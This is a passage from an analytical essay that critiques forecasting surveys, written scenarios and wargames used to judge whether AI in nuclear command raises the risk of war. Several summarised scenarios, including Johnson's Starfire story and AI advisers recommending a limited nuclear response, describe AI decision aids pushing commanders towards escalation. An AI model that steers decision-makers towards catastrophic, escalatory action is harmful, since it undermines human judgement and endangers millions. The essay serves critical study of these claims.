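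Kwong and colleagues still think the method is worth using, mainly because it shows how poorly anyone understands escalation. They regret giving each workshop a different adversary, which made the results hard to compare. They want forecasters to round to one significant figure, or even to the nearest power of ten, and to publish their uncertainty. They also warn that forecasting will not reliably show how the likelihood of escalation changes under different courses of action. Adopting AI is one such course of action, so the warning also applies to forecasts of its effect on escalation.

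The workshop questions didn't cover AI. It appears once in the China and North Korea scenarios, as a faked photograph of a Chinese general's arrest. A later study could ask each participant for the same probabilities with and without a specific AI system. People who disagree greatly about the level of risk might still agree on the ratio between the two probabilities. Something similar happened at Carnegie, where the three groups gave fairly similar rankings of the steps at which prevention would help most.

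### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

Williams and colleagues, working for the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner the Open Nuclear Network, asked whether, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people worldwide within a five-year period, rather than asking about single crises. Between March and August 2024 they surveyed 110 experts, nearly all with at least five years' relevant experience or a relevant graduate degree, and 41 "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They asked each expert they approached to nominate two people who would agree with them and two who would disagree, which was a sensible way to guard against the narrow networks from which most workshops draw. Even so, few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia.

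The median forecast was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent in a separate sample of 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent.

Experts and superforecasters differed more on the danger most relevant to AI in early warning, a launch by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack. The median expert gave this a 1.3 per cent chance before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.1 per cent.

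The superforecasters' records are only a limited reason to side with them, because those records come mostly from questions that resolved within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions they had answered in 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did about equally well.

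To measure forecasting skill before outcomes were known, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answers. The experts who were worst at predicting the group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe gave a median estimate of 25 per cent themselves, against 2 per cent for the best third. This is weak evidence that the pessimists are wrong, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone far from the median will therefore predict it badly, whether or not they are right about nuclear war.

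The survey did not ask how much risk AI adds, but one item described a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would agree on a way to assess AI models in NC3 and a moratorium on high-risk ones. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. Some of the experts' figure may reflect goodwill towards any reasonable proposal rather than a belief that AI accounts for a fifth of the risk, since the median expert credited each of the survey's six general policies with a cut of between 9 and 25 per cent.

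Another item gave less support to the usual worries. Participants considered a future in which experts judge Chinese, Russian or American missile submarines to be significantly less reliable for retaliation because tracking has improved. The median participant would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

The later article announced in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* gives the same medians, so it is not an update. The Open Nuclear Network has since worked with another forecasting group, the Swift Centre, on a narrower question. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports a 1.3 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030.

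### What the quiet years since 1945 imply

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in the past. For nuclear use in war since 1945 the frequency is zero, and nobody believes the risk is zero. Two standard rules deal with this. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* years, Laplace's rule estimates the yearly probability as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

which follows from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1, and gives

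(*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

With no nuclear use in 81 years, Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or 1.2 per cent a year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/82, or 0.6 per cent. These estimates differ only because they start from different prior assumptions, and the record is compatible with rates up to about 3.6 per cent. Counting 1945 as a year with nuclear use raises them to 2.4 and 1.8 per cent. There are good reasons to exclude 1945, since Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed and could not retaliate, but excluding it is also a judgement. Peter Scoblic made a similar objection to a 2022 forecast, arguing that if a forecaster treats the possible outcomes of a nuclear strike as equally likely, the answer depends on how finely they divide those outcomes.

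Converting the forecasts to yearly rates makes them easier to compare.

| Who, or which rule | Event | Forecast | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 81 years | Any use in war | – | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior, 81 years | Any use in war | – | 0.6% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Lugar's 79 experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
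| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Hu and colleagues | US–China nuclear exchange by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Much of the variation arises because the forecasts cover different events. A single weapon used at sea would count in the top rows but not as a catastrophe with 10 million deaths. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as "the risk of nuclear war" should specify the event it covers.

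A few decades of observation will not settle whether AI has changed the risk of nuclear use. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year without AI and AI doubles it. The chance of thirty years without nuclear use is then 0.98³⁰, or 55 per cent, compared with 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent, if AI makes no difference. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely would, after thirty such years, be only 58 per cent confident that AI had made no difference. It would take about 295 years without nuclear use to favour that view by 20 to 1. Nuclear use within the thirty years would also be weak evidence, because its probability is 45 per cent if AI doubles the risk and 26 per cent if AI makes no difference, which favours the doubling by less than 2 to 1.

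### Forecasts with an "if" in them

The forecasts that policymakers most want are conditional, and they can't be tested if the condition is never met. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Kwong and colleagues cite, US intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50 per cent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The estimate apparently helped to set off a diplomatic campaign, but Russia withdrew from the city that November, so its accuracy can't be known. The forecasts in the Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* can't be tested either, because they concern the 90 days after a nuclear detonation in Europe that did not happen.

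Conditional forecasts can at least be tested for consistency. If *E* is the condition and *N* is nuclear use, then

P(*N*) = P(*E*) × P(*N* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*N* | not *E*)

so the overall forecast has to lie between the two conditional ones. Williams and colleagues discarded answers that broke this rule or contradicted the participant's written reasons. These were fewer than 5 per cent of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one.

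The equation also shows how likely a forecast is to go unscored. Hu and colleagues put the chance of a US–China exchange at 3.4 per cent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1 per cent if it does not. For these two figures to average 1.3 per cent, the chance of deployment must be about 9 per cent. So there is roughly a 91 per cent chance that the weapons will not be deployed and that the 3.4 per cent figure, which supports their report's main conclusion, cannot be tested.

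If the deployment did happen, it might not be the cause of the higher risk, because Washington would be more likely to send the weapons when relations with Beijing were already bad. Williams and colleagues let participants count everything they could infer from an event, but told them to count only what a policy itself would cause. Participants asked about AI should likewise be told to count only its effects, since the most fearful governments may also automate the most.

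### Asking about things that will happen sooner

A partial remedy is to forecast nearer events on the supposed route to war. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked experienced forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus how likely the United States and China each were to make a neural network an essential part of their NC3 by January 2028, for tasks such as choosing targets or cleaning up noisy signals. The median forecast was 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

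Those figures look low because the question counts only what credible public reports reveal by 2038, so secret adoption would not count. One forecaster thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the United States would adopt the technology and a 35 per cent chance that the public would find out if it did, which gives a 21 per cent chance of a "yes". For China, the same forecaster thought adoption more likely, at 70 per cent, but public discovery less likely, at 15 per cent, which lowers the chance of a "yes" to about 11 per cent. The head of US Strategic Command recently said that AI is integral to the command's mission, but that statement would not settle the American question without details of what the software does.

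Near-term questions work better when they concern public facts, such as whether a government issues a statement on human control. They can also expose errors in the assumptions behind longer forecasts. In the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute scored, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. Forecasters who make that mistake may also expect armed forces to adopt AI later than they will, but they could correct the date and still not know whether adoption makes nuclear war more likely.

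Forecasters would have to estimate the risk of nuclear war with and without a stated AI capability to show how much they think AI changes it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* did this for biological weapons. It asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, first overall and then assuming that AI lets 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts synthesise influenza. Neither the Carnegie workshops nor the 2024 survey made this comparison for nuclear war, so their probabilities are not evidence that AI raises the risk. A survey that did would measure how much danger informed people attribute to AI, and the Carnegie results suggest they might disagree by several powers of ten.

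## Judging written scenarios

Participants in the Carnegie workshops read the opening of an invented crisis and estimated where it would lead. Some writers instead write the whole crisis, ending in a nuclear explosion, and offer the story as evidence. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, has written several such stories and published a method for constructing them.

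*‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) revived the Cold War idea of catalytic war. Strategists at the time worried mainly that a small nuclear power would start a war between the superpowers. Johnson thinks AI is making such a war more plausible, and that a group with no nuclear weapons could now start one by deceiving both sides.

Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a Modern War Institute piece based on that article, contains three very short scenarios. In one, State A hires hackers to make a fake video of State B's commanders plotting a first strike on State C. The hackers leak it into State C's AI-assisted intelligence system, State C attacks, and State B escalates because it fears losing its leaders. Johnson admits that such stories could end differently, for example if the accused government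 reassured its rival privately. But he twice calls a dangerous turn of events "easy to imagine", as if that were a reason to expect it.

### How Johnson builds a scenario

Historians use counterfactuals when they ask whether the First World War would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived. *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (Johnson, 2022) applies the same reasoning to events that have not happened yet, an idea from the political scientist Steven Weber. To write a "future counterfactual", a person chooses a starting event and an outcome and works out the causes that connect them.

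Johnson adapts rules for writing good scenarios from the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. Each step should follow logically from the one before and fit known facts and established theory. The technology should exist or be in development. The author should say what evidence would count against the hypothesis, and should use few steps, because events could go differently at each one. The purpose is to challenge the "official future", meaning the assumptions a bureaucracy uses to plan. For example, a defence ministry that takes its crisis hotline for granted might learn from a scenario in which neither side believes what the other says on it.

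Johnson describes the 2022 scenarios as "illustrative rather than empirically exhaustive" and assigns them no probabilities. In the 2024 article on AI-enabled warfare, Johnson writes that the scenarios are meant to "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" assumptions, and concedes that the approach uses unfalsifiable hypotheses.

Johnson is less modest in his conclusions. He ends each of the 2022 scenarios by saying that it supports the hypothesis that nuclear rivals are more likely to use force in ways that could escalate if they have the new technologies.

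The 2024 article uses its stories to choose between two theories. In the "red-line" model, nuclear weapons limit how far conflicts escalate, so small clashes carry a negligible risk of all-out nuclear war. In the "brinkmanship" model, every clash carries some risk of nuclear war that nobody can remove. One story begins at 06:30 on a June morning in 2030, when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. Both governments follow their AI advisers' recommendations. By 07:55 the American system is recommending a limited nuclear response, and millions of people die in the conflict. Johnson concludes that the scenarios support the brinkmanship model.

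The events in Johnson's story can't support the brinkmanship model, because Johnson chose the ending. A footnote to the story mentions that American or Chinese commanders might instead buy time to think and avert the war. If Johnson had written that version, the same starting assumptions would have led to an ending that fits the red-line model. The story illustrates what the brinkmanship model means, but testing the model requires an outcome that the author doesn't control.

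### Seven steps to a nuclear strike

One of the 2022 scenarios is a catalytic war. It starts early in a conflict in the South China Sea, and its plot divides into seven steps:

1. A third party, perhaps a terrorist group, attacks the early-warning satellites of both the United States and China, and nobody can trace the attack.
2. Each government blames the other and expects a first strike.
3. The United States raises its nuclear alert.
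4. To signal resolve, the United States attacks China's conventional command network with malware.
5. The malware accidentally disables part of China's nuclear command system, and Beijing thinks this was deliberate.
6. China delegates launch authority to AI decision-support systems.
7. China fires nuclear weapons at American bases in Guam.

Suppose a reader finds all seven steps likely and gives each one a 70 per cent chance. As with the Carnegie thresholds, the probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which is 0.7⁷ = 0.082, or about 8 per cent. At 50 per cent a step, it is 0.8 per cent.

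Each of these figures is conditional on all the steps before it. At step 6, the reader must estimate how likely China is to give software launch authority during a war, after its leaders have concluded that the United States attacked their nuclear command system. The probability might be one in a million on an ordinary day, but multiplying ordinary-day figures would make almost any war look impossible.

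A 70 per cent chance is very generous for step 1, which requires a group with the skill to attack two great powers' satellites without leaving a trace and a reason to do it. If that step has a 1 per cent chance and the others stay at 70 per cent, the probability of the whole story is about 0.12 per cent. All these figures also assume that there is a conflict in the South China Sea.

However, the 8 per cent is the probability of this exact story, and a nuclear strike on Guam in such a crisis is more likely than that because some of the steps are not necessary for it. China might fire on Guam even if the United States had not raised its alert, or if Chinese generals had kept launch authority. Without steps 3 and 6, five steps remain, and at 70 per cent each they give 17 per cent.

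The list also shows that little of the story depends on AI. AI appears explicitly only at step 6, where a general with advance permission to fire could take its place. Johnson says that force would be much less likely without the new technologies, but does not write a version of the scenario without them. To support a claim about AI, an author has to say which step AI makes more likely and by how much. If AI raises the probability of one step from 0.5 to 0.7 and changes nothing else, the whole chain becomes 1.4 times as likely.

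### Why a detailed story seems likely

Readers seldom do this multiplication, and added detail often makes a scenario seem more likely to them. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that it and the United States would suspend relations.

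The combination can't be more probable than the break in relations alone, because every case of the combination is also a case of the break:

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*B*)

Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together, and 0.14 per cent for the break alone. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters also put the probability of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 per cent.

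Tversky and Kahneman thought that a cause or motive makes an outcome easier to believe. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation. On average, they ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely than the same statement with "to prevent him from talking to the police" added. Nuclear scenarios often include such motives. In Johnson's story, the United States sends its malware to signal resolve, and China fires partly because of political pressure at home. These reasons make the steps easier to understand, but a government cannot be more likely to attack for one stated reason than to attack at all.

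Confusion over the word "probability" can't explain all of this. Tversky and Kahneman also let 125 students bet on sequences of die rolls for a real prize of $25. Sixty-five per cent chose a sequence that was identical to another option except for one extra roll at the beginning, so it could win only if the shorter one did too.

Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In a 1982 experiment, people who imagined being arrested for a crime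 came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

The effect can also go the other way. In a later experiment, students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, but imagining symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, made the disease seem less likely. A reader who struggles to picture a nuclear war may therefore underestimate its probability. However, these experiments were about elections and illnesses, and they don't show how large either error would be when a specialist on Taiwan judges a nuclear crisis.

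### When software writes the story

In a 2026 article, Johnson extends this concern to generative AI, software that produces text and images. Armed forces could use it to produce a constant supply of invented crises with moving maps and probabilities. Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight" and thinks it could make extreme escalation seem plausible, or even normal, to planners who see it often enough.

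The article makes its case partly through another scenario. In 2028 an American system called Starfire displays an 82 per cent probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours, with projected missile paths and a simulation of China's decisions. An intelligence officer suggests that China may only be holding a drill, but the admiral won't take the risk. American forces raise their alert level, Chinese commanders mistake this for preparations to attack, and China mobilises its missile brigades. Starfire's estimate then rises to 95 per cent.

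Johnson also suspects that language models lean towards escalation because the scholars they learn from have written much more about how wars start than about crises that ended without war. This is a good point, and it applies to human authors too, since a scenario in which the crisis is easily resolved would be hard to publish.

The evidence for synthetic foresight is still indirect. It consists of research on how people defer to software, older work on intelligence failures, and stories that Johnson wrote with help from ChatGPT and other language models. Johnson proposes wargames that could test the idea.

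The warning is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's 2022 method. He noted that people find an event more plausible when they read about it in vivid and narrow terms, and recommended using this tendency "to good effect" to make readers take unlikely disasters seriously. But if vividness can mislead an admiral reading a machine's scenario, it can also mislead a minister reading one by a professor. Johnson might answer that ministers start out too complacent, so making them more fearful brings their views closer to the truth. That may be true, but a vivid scenario would have the same effect even if it were badly reasoned.

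### Many routes to the same end

The multiplication of steps applies to one chain, and a nuclear war needs only one of many possible chains to reach its end. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with the 8.2 per cent probability calculated above. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.082)¹⁰ = 0.58

or 58 per cent. A critic can therefore read ten scenarios, correctly dismiss each as unlikely, and still be wrong to think that nuclear war is unlikely.

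Tversky and Kahneman argued that when people think in scenarios, they tend to judge an outcome at the end of a series of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who reads a nuclear scenario may therefore overestimate the probability of the events it describes and underestimate the combined probability of the scenarios nobody wrote.

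How much the extra routes add depends on whether they are independent. Johnson's three 2022 scenarios are not independent, because none of them can happen without a crisis between the United States and China. Johnson also describes their causes as interdependent and mutually reinforcing.

The table shows what happens if ten seven-step routes share their first three steps and then separate. Every step has the same conditional probability, and each route's last four steps are independent of the other routes' last four.

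| Chance of each step | One route | Ten routes with three shared steps | Ten independent routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 32% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 5.9% | 7.5% |

If each step has a probability of 0.7, the shared opening cuts the total probability from 58 to 32 per cent, which is still about four times the probability of a single route. The probability of each step matters more here than the overlap. Lowering each step's probability from 0.7 to 0.5 makes a single route about ten times less likely, and nobody has data that could distinguish 0.7 from 0.5 for a step such as "Beijing thinks this was deliberate".

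### Which estimate was wrong?

The Istanbul experiment is also weaker evidence against scenarios than it first appears. Different people answered the two questions, so no forecaster contradicted themselves. Those asked only about diplomatic relations had to think of possible causes on their own, and some may not have considered an invasion of Poland. If so, their average of 0.14 per cent was too low, and mentioning the invasion in the other question prevented the same oversight. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth.

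Tversky and Kahneman accepted that people might overestimate the events that come easily to mind, underestimate the others, or do both. In one of their studies, people's estimates of how many seven-letter words end in "-ing" were three times their estimates of how many have *n* as the sixth letter, even though every word in the first group is also in the second. When searching for words with an *n*, most people probably don't think of "-ing", so they miss a large group.

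People asked "how likely is nuclear war?" may likewise think of only one or two causes and so underestimate the risk. Dividing the event into cases, which psychologists call unpacking, can correct this. It can also produce an overestimate if readers give each case a few per cent just because it is on the list. Twenty cases at 3 per cent each would add up to 60 per cent.

Asking for counts rather than percentages helps people avoid at least some of these errors. In one version of a health question, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100, only 25 per cent made this mistake. The rate fell to 11 per cent when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A scenario's author could ask readers to imagine 1,000 crises with the same beginning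 and estimate how many would reach each step.

### Showing that something can happen

A scenario is most useful for refuting the belief that an outcome is impossible, because one coherent route is enough, even if it is improbable. But every step must actually be possible, however well the scenario is written. Step 5 in Johnson's chain, for instance, requires a path for malware to get from China's conventional command network to its nuclear one. If Chinese engineers found that no such path existed, they could rule out this route, and the scenario would still have been useful because it helped them know where to look.

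Real incidents support the early steps of catalytic scenarios better than the late ones. In 2016 a false news report said that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. In 2017 American soldiers and their families in South Korea received fake evacuation orders by text message, and the military quickly exposed them as fake. In both cases somebody corrected the falsehood before it led to violence. Neither incident happened during a war, when a correction might come too late or seem like another trick.

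A chain also shows where prevention would help. If better communication cut the chance of step 2, mistaken blame, from 0.7 to 0.1, the probability of the whole story would fall from 8.2 to 1.2 per cent. Every other scenario that depends on the same mistake would also become less likely. We can reason this way without knowing the true probability of the story, provided we know that the step is necessary and that the remedy works.

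### A checklist for reading a scenario

1. **Estimate first.** Write down the probability of the outcome before reading the story and again afterwards. If the estimate has changed, name the fact that changed it.
2. **Compare the introduction with the conclusion.** An author who promises to illustrate a risk may end by claiming to have found support for it.
3. **List the steps and cross out any that the ending does not need.** The remaining steps are the ones to judge.
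4. **Give each step a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply.** Use a high and a low figure for each step, since the gap between the two products will probably be large.
5. **Retell the story without AI.** If it still ends in nuclear war, find the step that AI is supposed to make more likely and look for evidence that it does.
6. **Look for exits.** At every step, ask what a frightened but competent official could do instead, and whether the author gives a reason why nobody does it.
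7. **Change one assumption at a time.** If a small change, such as a different leader or another hour to decide, leads to peace, the outcome depends heavily on that assumption.
8. **Mark the steps that several scenarios share before adding up their probabilities.** Ten stories that all begin with the same crisis over Taiwan are not ten independent risks.
9. **Find out how people have used the story.** Johnson notes that American think tanks used the novel *Ghost Fleet* to argue for a faster shift of US policy towards Asia. They may have been right about Asia, but a novel was not evidence for it.

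## How a human wargame is built and what it can measure

In a wargame, players decide what each side does, whereas a written scenario's author makes all the decisions, so a wargame's outcome can surprise its designer. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, discusses an article on wargaming as a research method by the political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider. They define a wargame as having human players, an immersive scenario, rules that limit the players, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. A survey has no such outcomes, because respondents don't face the consequences of their answers.

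*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) describes three uses for these games. A teaching game makes an idea such as deterrence vivid for students or officers. An exploratory game shows what information and options matter in an unfamiliar crisis. An analytical game tests a hypothesis, so it needs a comparison.

People often treat exploratory games as if they were analytical. The American game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) says the game helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. That change may have been wise, but a single game has no comparison group, so it couldn't show which of its features led to the exchange.

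### From the question to the debrief

"Does AI make nuclear war more likely?" is too broad a question for a game. Goldblum and Reddie suggest comparing escalation with and without decision-support algorithms. The organisers would randomly assign teams to play with such a program (the treatment) or without one, and choose an outcome they can count, such as whether a team orders a nuclear attack.

The designers then write the scenario, with real or invented countries. Players know a lot about real countries, but may act out what they think Beijing or Moscow would do. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (2022), Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues report that even a superficial resemblance to a real country changed how people played in early tests. Their final map avoided familiar shapes and had no country coloured red. But invented countries have no history, allies or voters, and someone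 who would never bomb a real city may be willing to bomb an invented one.

Next, the organisers decide who plays. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue that elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than ordinary survey samples do. But senior officials are few and busy, so a study that relies on them can run few games. Studies that use students or paid online players can run hundreds, but it is harder to show that a president would behave like those players.

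In an open game, everyone sees all the forces and knows all the rules. In a closed game, as Mouat (2025) describes it in a lecture, the teams sit in separate rooms and send orders to an umpire, who keeps the master map and tells each team only what its side would know. A study of inadvertent escalation probably needs a closed game, because the players have to be able to misread each other. But closed games need more staff than open ones, and a garbled report can change the result.

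The opponent can take three forms:

- **One-sided.** Nobody plays the enemy. In the International Crisis Wargame, which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, each team read about a crisis with an invented neighbour and wrote a response. Every team faced the same problem, so their answers are easy to compare. But the second scenario was the same whatever a team did in the first, so players never saw the consequences that Schneider's own definition of a wargame requires.
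- **Scripted.** Staff play the enemy from a prepared list, perhaps mobilising on the first move and firing a warning shot on the second. Players experience a response, but the enemy can't exploit their mistakes or accept a compromise that the script left out.
- **Two-sided.** People play both sides. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* quotes William McCarty-Little, who brought wargaming to the US Naval War College in the 1880s, on the need for "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". Only this form can show two sides provoking each other. It is also expensive, since sixty teams give sixty one-sided games but only thirty two-sided ones.

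Teams can invent their own moves or choose them from a menu. A team that invents its moves can make a secret offer that no designer thought of, but someone must later decide whether the offer counts as de-escalation. A menu makes moves easy to count, but it also suggests actions, and a team that sees "nuclear attack" printed on a form may consider it sooner than it otherwise would.

Umpires or fixed rules then determine what the players' moves achieve, a step called adjudication. A panel of umpires can rule on almost any move the players think of, but two panels may rule differently on the same move. Fixed rules, with or without dice, are the same for every game but allow only the moves their designers foresaw.

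Finally, the organisers record the game and hold a debrief, in which players explain what they were trying to do. Software can log every move in an online game, but note-takers at a tabletop game miss some of what happens. Players in the debrief have also just learned how the game ended, so they may remember their reasons as better than they were.

### SIGNAL, a game played 425 times

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used an online game called SIGNAL to test whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Some strategists think such weapons strengthen deterrence, while others fear that leaders would be more willing to use them.

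Three players control the invented countries Green, Purple and Orange, and only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In each of five rounds, players negotiate by chat, place tokens where they might act and pay to lay cards face down. The back of a card shows whether its action is nuclear, conventional or for building, but not the specific action. Players then take turns carrying out their actions. They score points for infrastructure, for resources and for keeping their own territory, always relative to the other two players.

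In 209 control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, each of which destroyed six hexagons of the map. In 216 treatment games, they also had a low-yield weapon, which destroyed one hexagon, and an electromagnetic weapon, which disabled infrastructure. The 1,275 players included university volunteers and people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

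Players used nuclear weapons about as often with the extra weapons as without them. Reddie and Goldblum's coefficients imply that players did so in 152 of the 209 control games (72.7 per cent) and 158 of the 216 treatment games (73.1 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points lower with the extra weapons to 9 points higher. A very large effect is therefore unlikely in this game, but the experiment does not rule out a moderate one in either direction.

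Nuclear use was this common partly because of how the game was designed. Letchford and colleagues did not want to discourage the behaviour they were studying, so they made nuclear weapons cost about as much as other military actions and left players to develop their own norms. Some players ignored the goals and used nuclear weapons at random. Players also knew which round was the last, after which nobody could retaliate. In 41 of the 310 games with nuclear use, players first used nuclear weapons in that round. Leaving it out lowers the share of games with nuclear use to 61 per cent in the control group and 66 per cent in the treatment group, and the difference is still not statistically significant.

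Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about similar crises, and there the addition of lower-yield nuclear weapons had a clear effect. About 33 per cent of those with only high-yield weapons recommended some nuclear use, against 64 per cent of those who also had lower-yield ones. But respondents could tick as many options as they liked, and the second group apparently had more nuclear options to tick. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only first choices, the figures were about 9 and 15 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant.

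In their later article, Goldblum and Reddie write that they used SIGNAL to find "some support" for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely, but the statistically significant support came from the survey rather than the game.

SIGNAL's designers left time out to keep the rules short, so building a town takes as long as a missile strike, and the game in this form couldn't be used to test a claim about decision time. Games with more players who had worked in national security did not differ significantly in nuclear use. This is mildly reassuring about using students as players, but few people who have worked in national security have advised a president in a crisis.

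### Counting teams, not players

Reddie's *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* lists several possible units of analysis, including the game, each player in a game and each player's round. A smaller unit gives a larger sample, but the extra observations may add little information.

For example, Reddie and Goldblum analysed nuclear use in SIGNAL twice, first with 425 games and then with the 850 players who had nuclear weapons. The estimated effect was 0.021 both times (on the logarithmic scale their model uses), but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 0.218 to 0.154. That is a factor of √2, exactly what would happen if someone entered every game twice. This did no harm here because the effect was close to zero, but in another study the same step could make a chance difference look like a real effect.

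The formula for correlated experts, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), also applies to the members of a team. If five people make one joint decision, *r* is 1 and they count as one observation. The International Crisis Wargame had 580 players but only 115 teams, so its sample size for decisions is 115. The effective sample size may be even smaller, because teams at the same event heard the same briefing and may have come from the same institution.

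### What zero nuclear attacks can mean

None of those 115 teams chose a nuclear attack in the first, milder scenario. The calculation that gave a limit of about 3.6 per cent a year for the record since 1945 also works for games. If *n* independent teams produce no attacks, the highest true rate *p* that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended using the rule for samples of more than 30. Their advice was for surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new operation.

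| Games without a nuclear attack | True rate could be as high as | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 115 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

So 0 of 115 teams is compatible with a rate of up to 2.6 per cent. Counting the 580 players instead of the teams would wrongly lower that limit to 0.5 per cent. The teams were also split among four versions of the game. If each version had about 29 teams, the limit for any one version is about 10 per cent.

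These limits account only for chance. They apply to teams like these playing this scenario. Adding teams would narrow them, but not to the true risk in a real crisis. Players used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of SIGNAL games and in none of the 115 responses to the milder crisis. I would guess this is mainly because the games are so different.

The rate of nuclear use in one wargame is a poor guide to the chance of nuclear use elsewhere. Comparing two groups in the same game is more informative, because the game's peculiarities affect both groups. But if no control team attacks, researchers can't tell whether the treatment makes players more restrained.

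### Stakes, suspicion and steering

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue that wargame players behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do. Tecott finds this plausible, but calls it a leap to conclude that players think as policymakers would when cities and millions of lives are at stake. The direction of the error is unclear, since players may be more reckless than policymakers would be because the bombs are imaginary, or more careful because they want to look responsible in front of colleagues.

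Games also give players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality, according to League and Dawson (2026) in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Players who have set aside an afternoon for a crisis rarely want to spend it waiting, whereas a real government can often wait a week. Organisers can reduce this bias by making "do nothing" and "ask for more information" formal moves with their own consequences.

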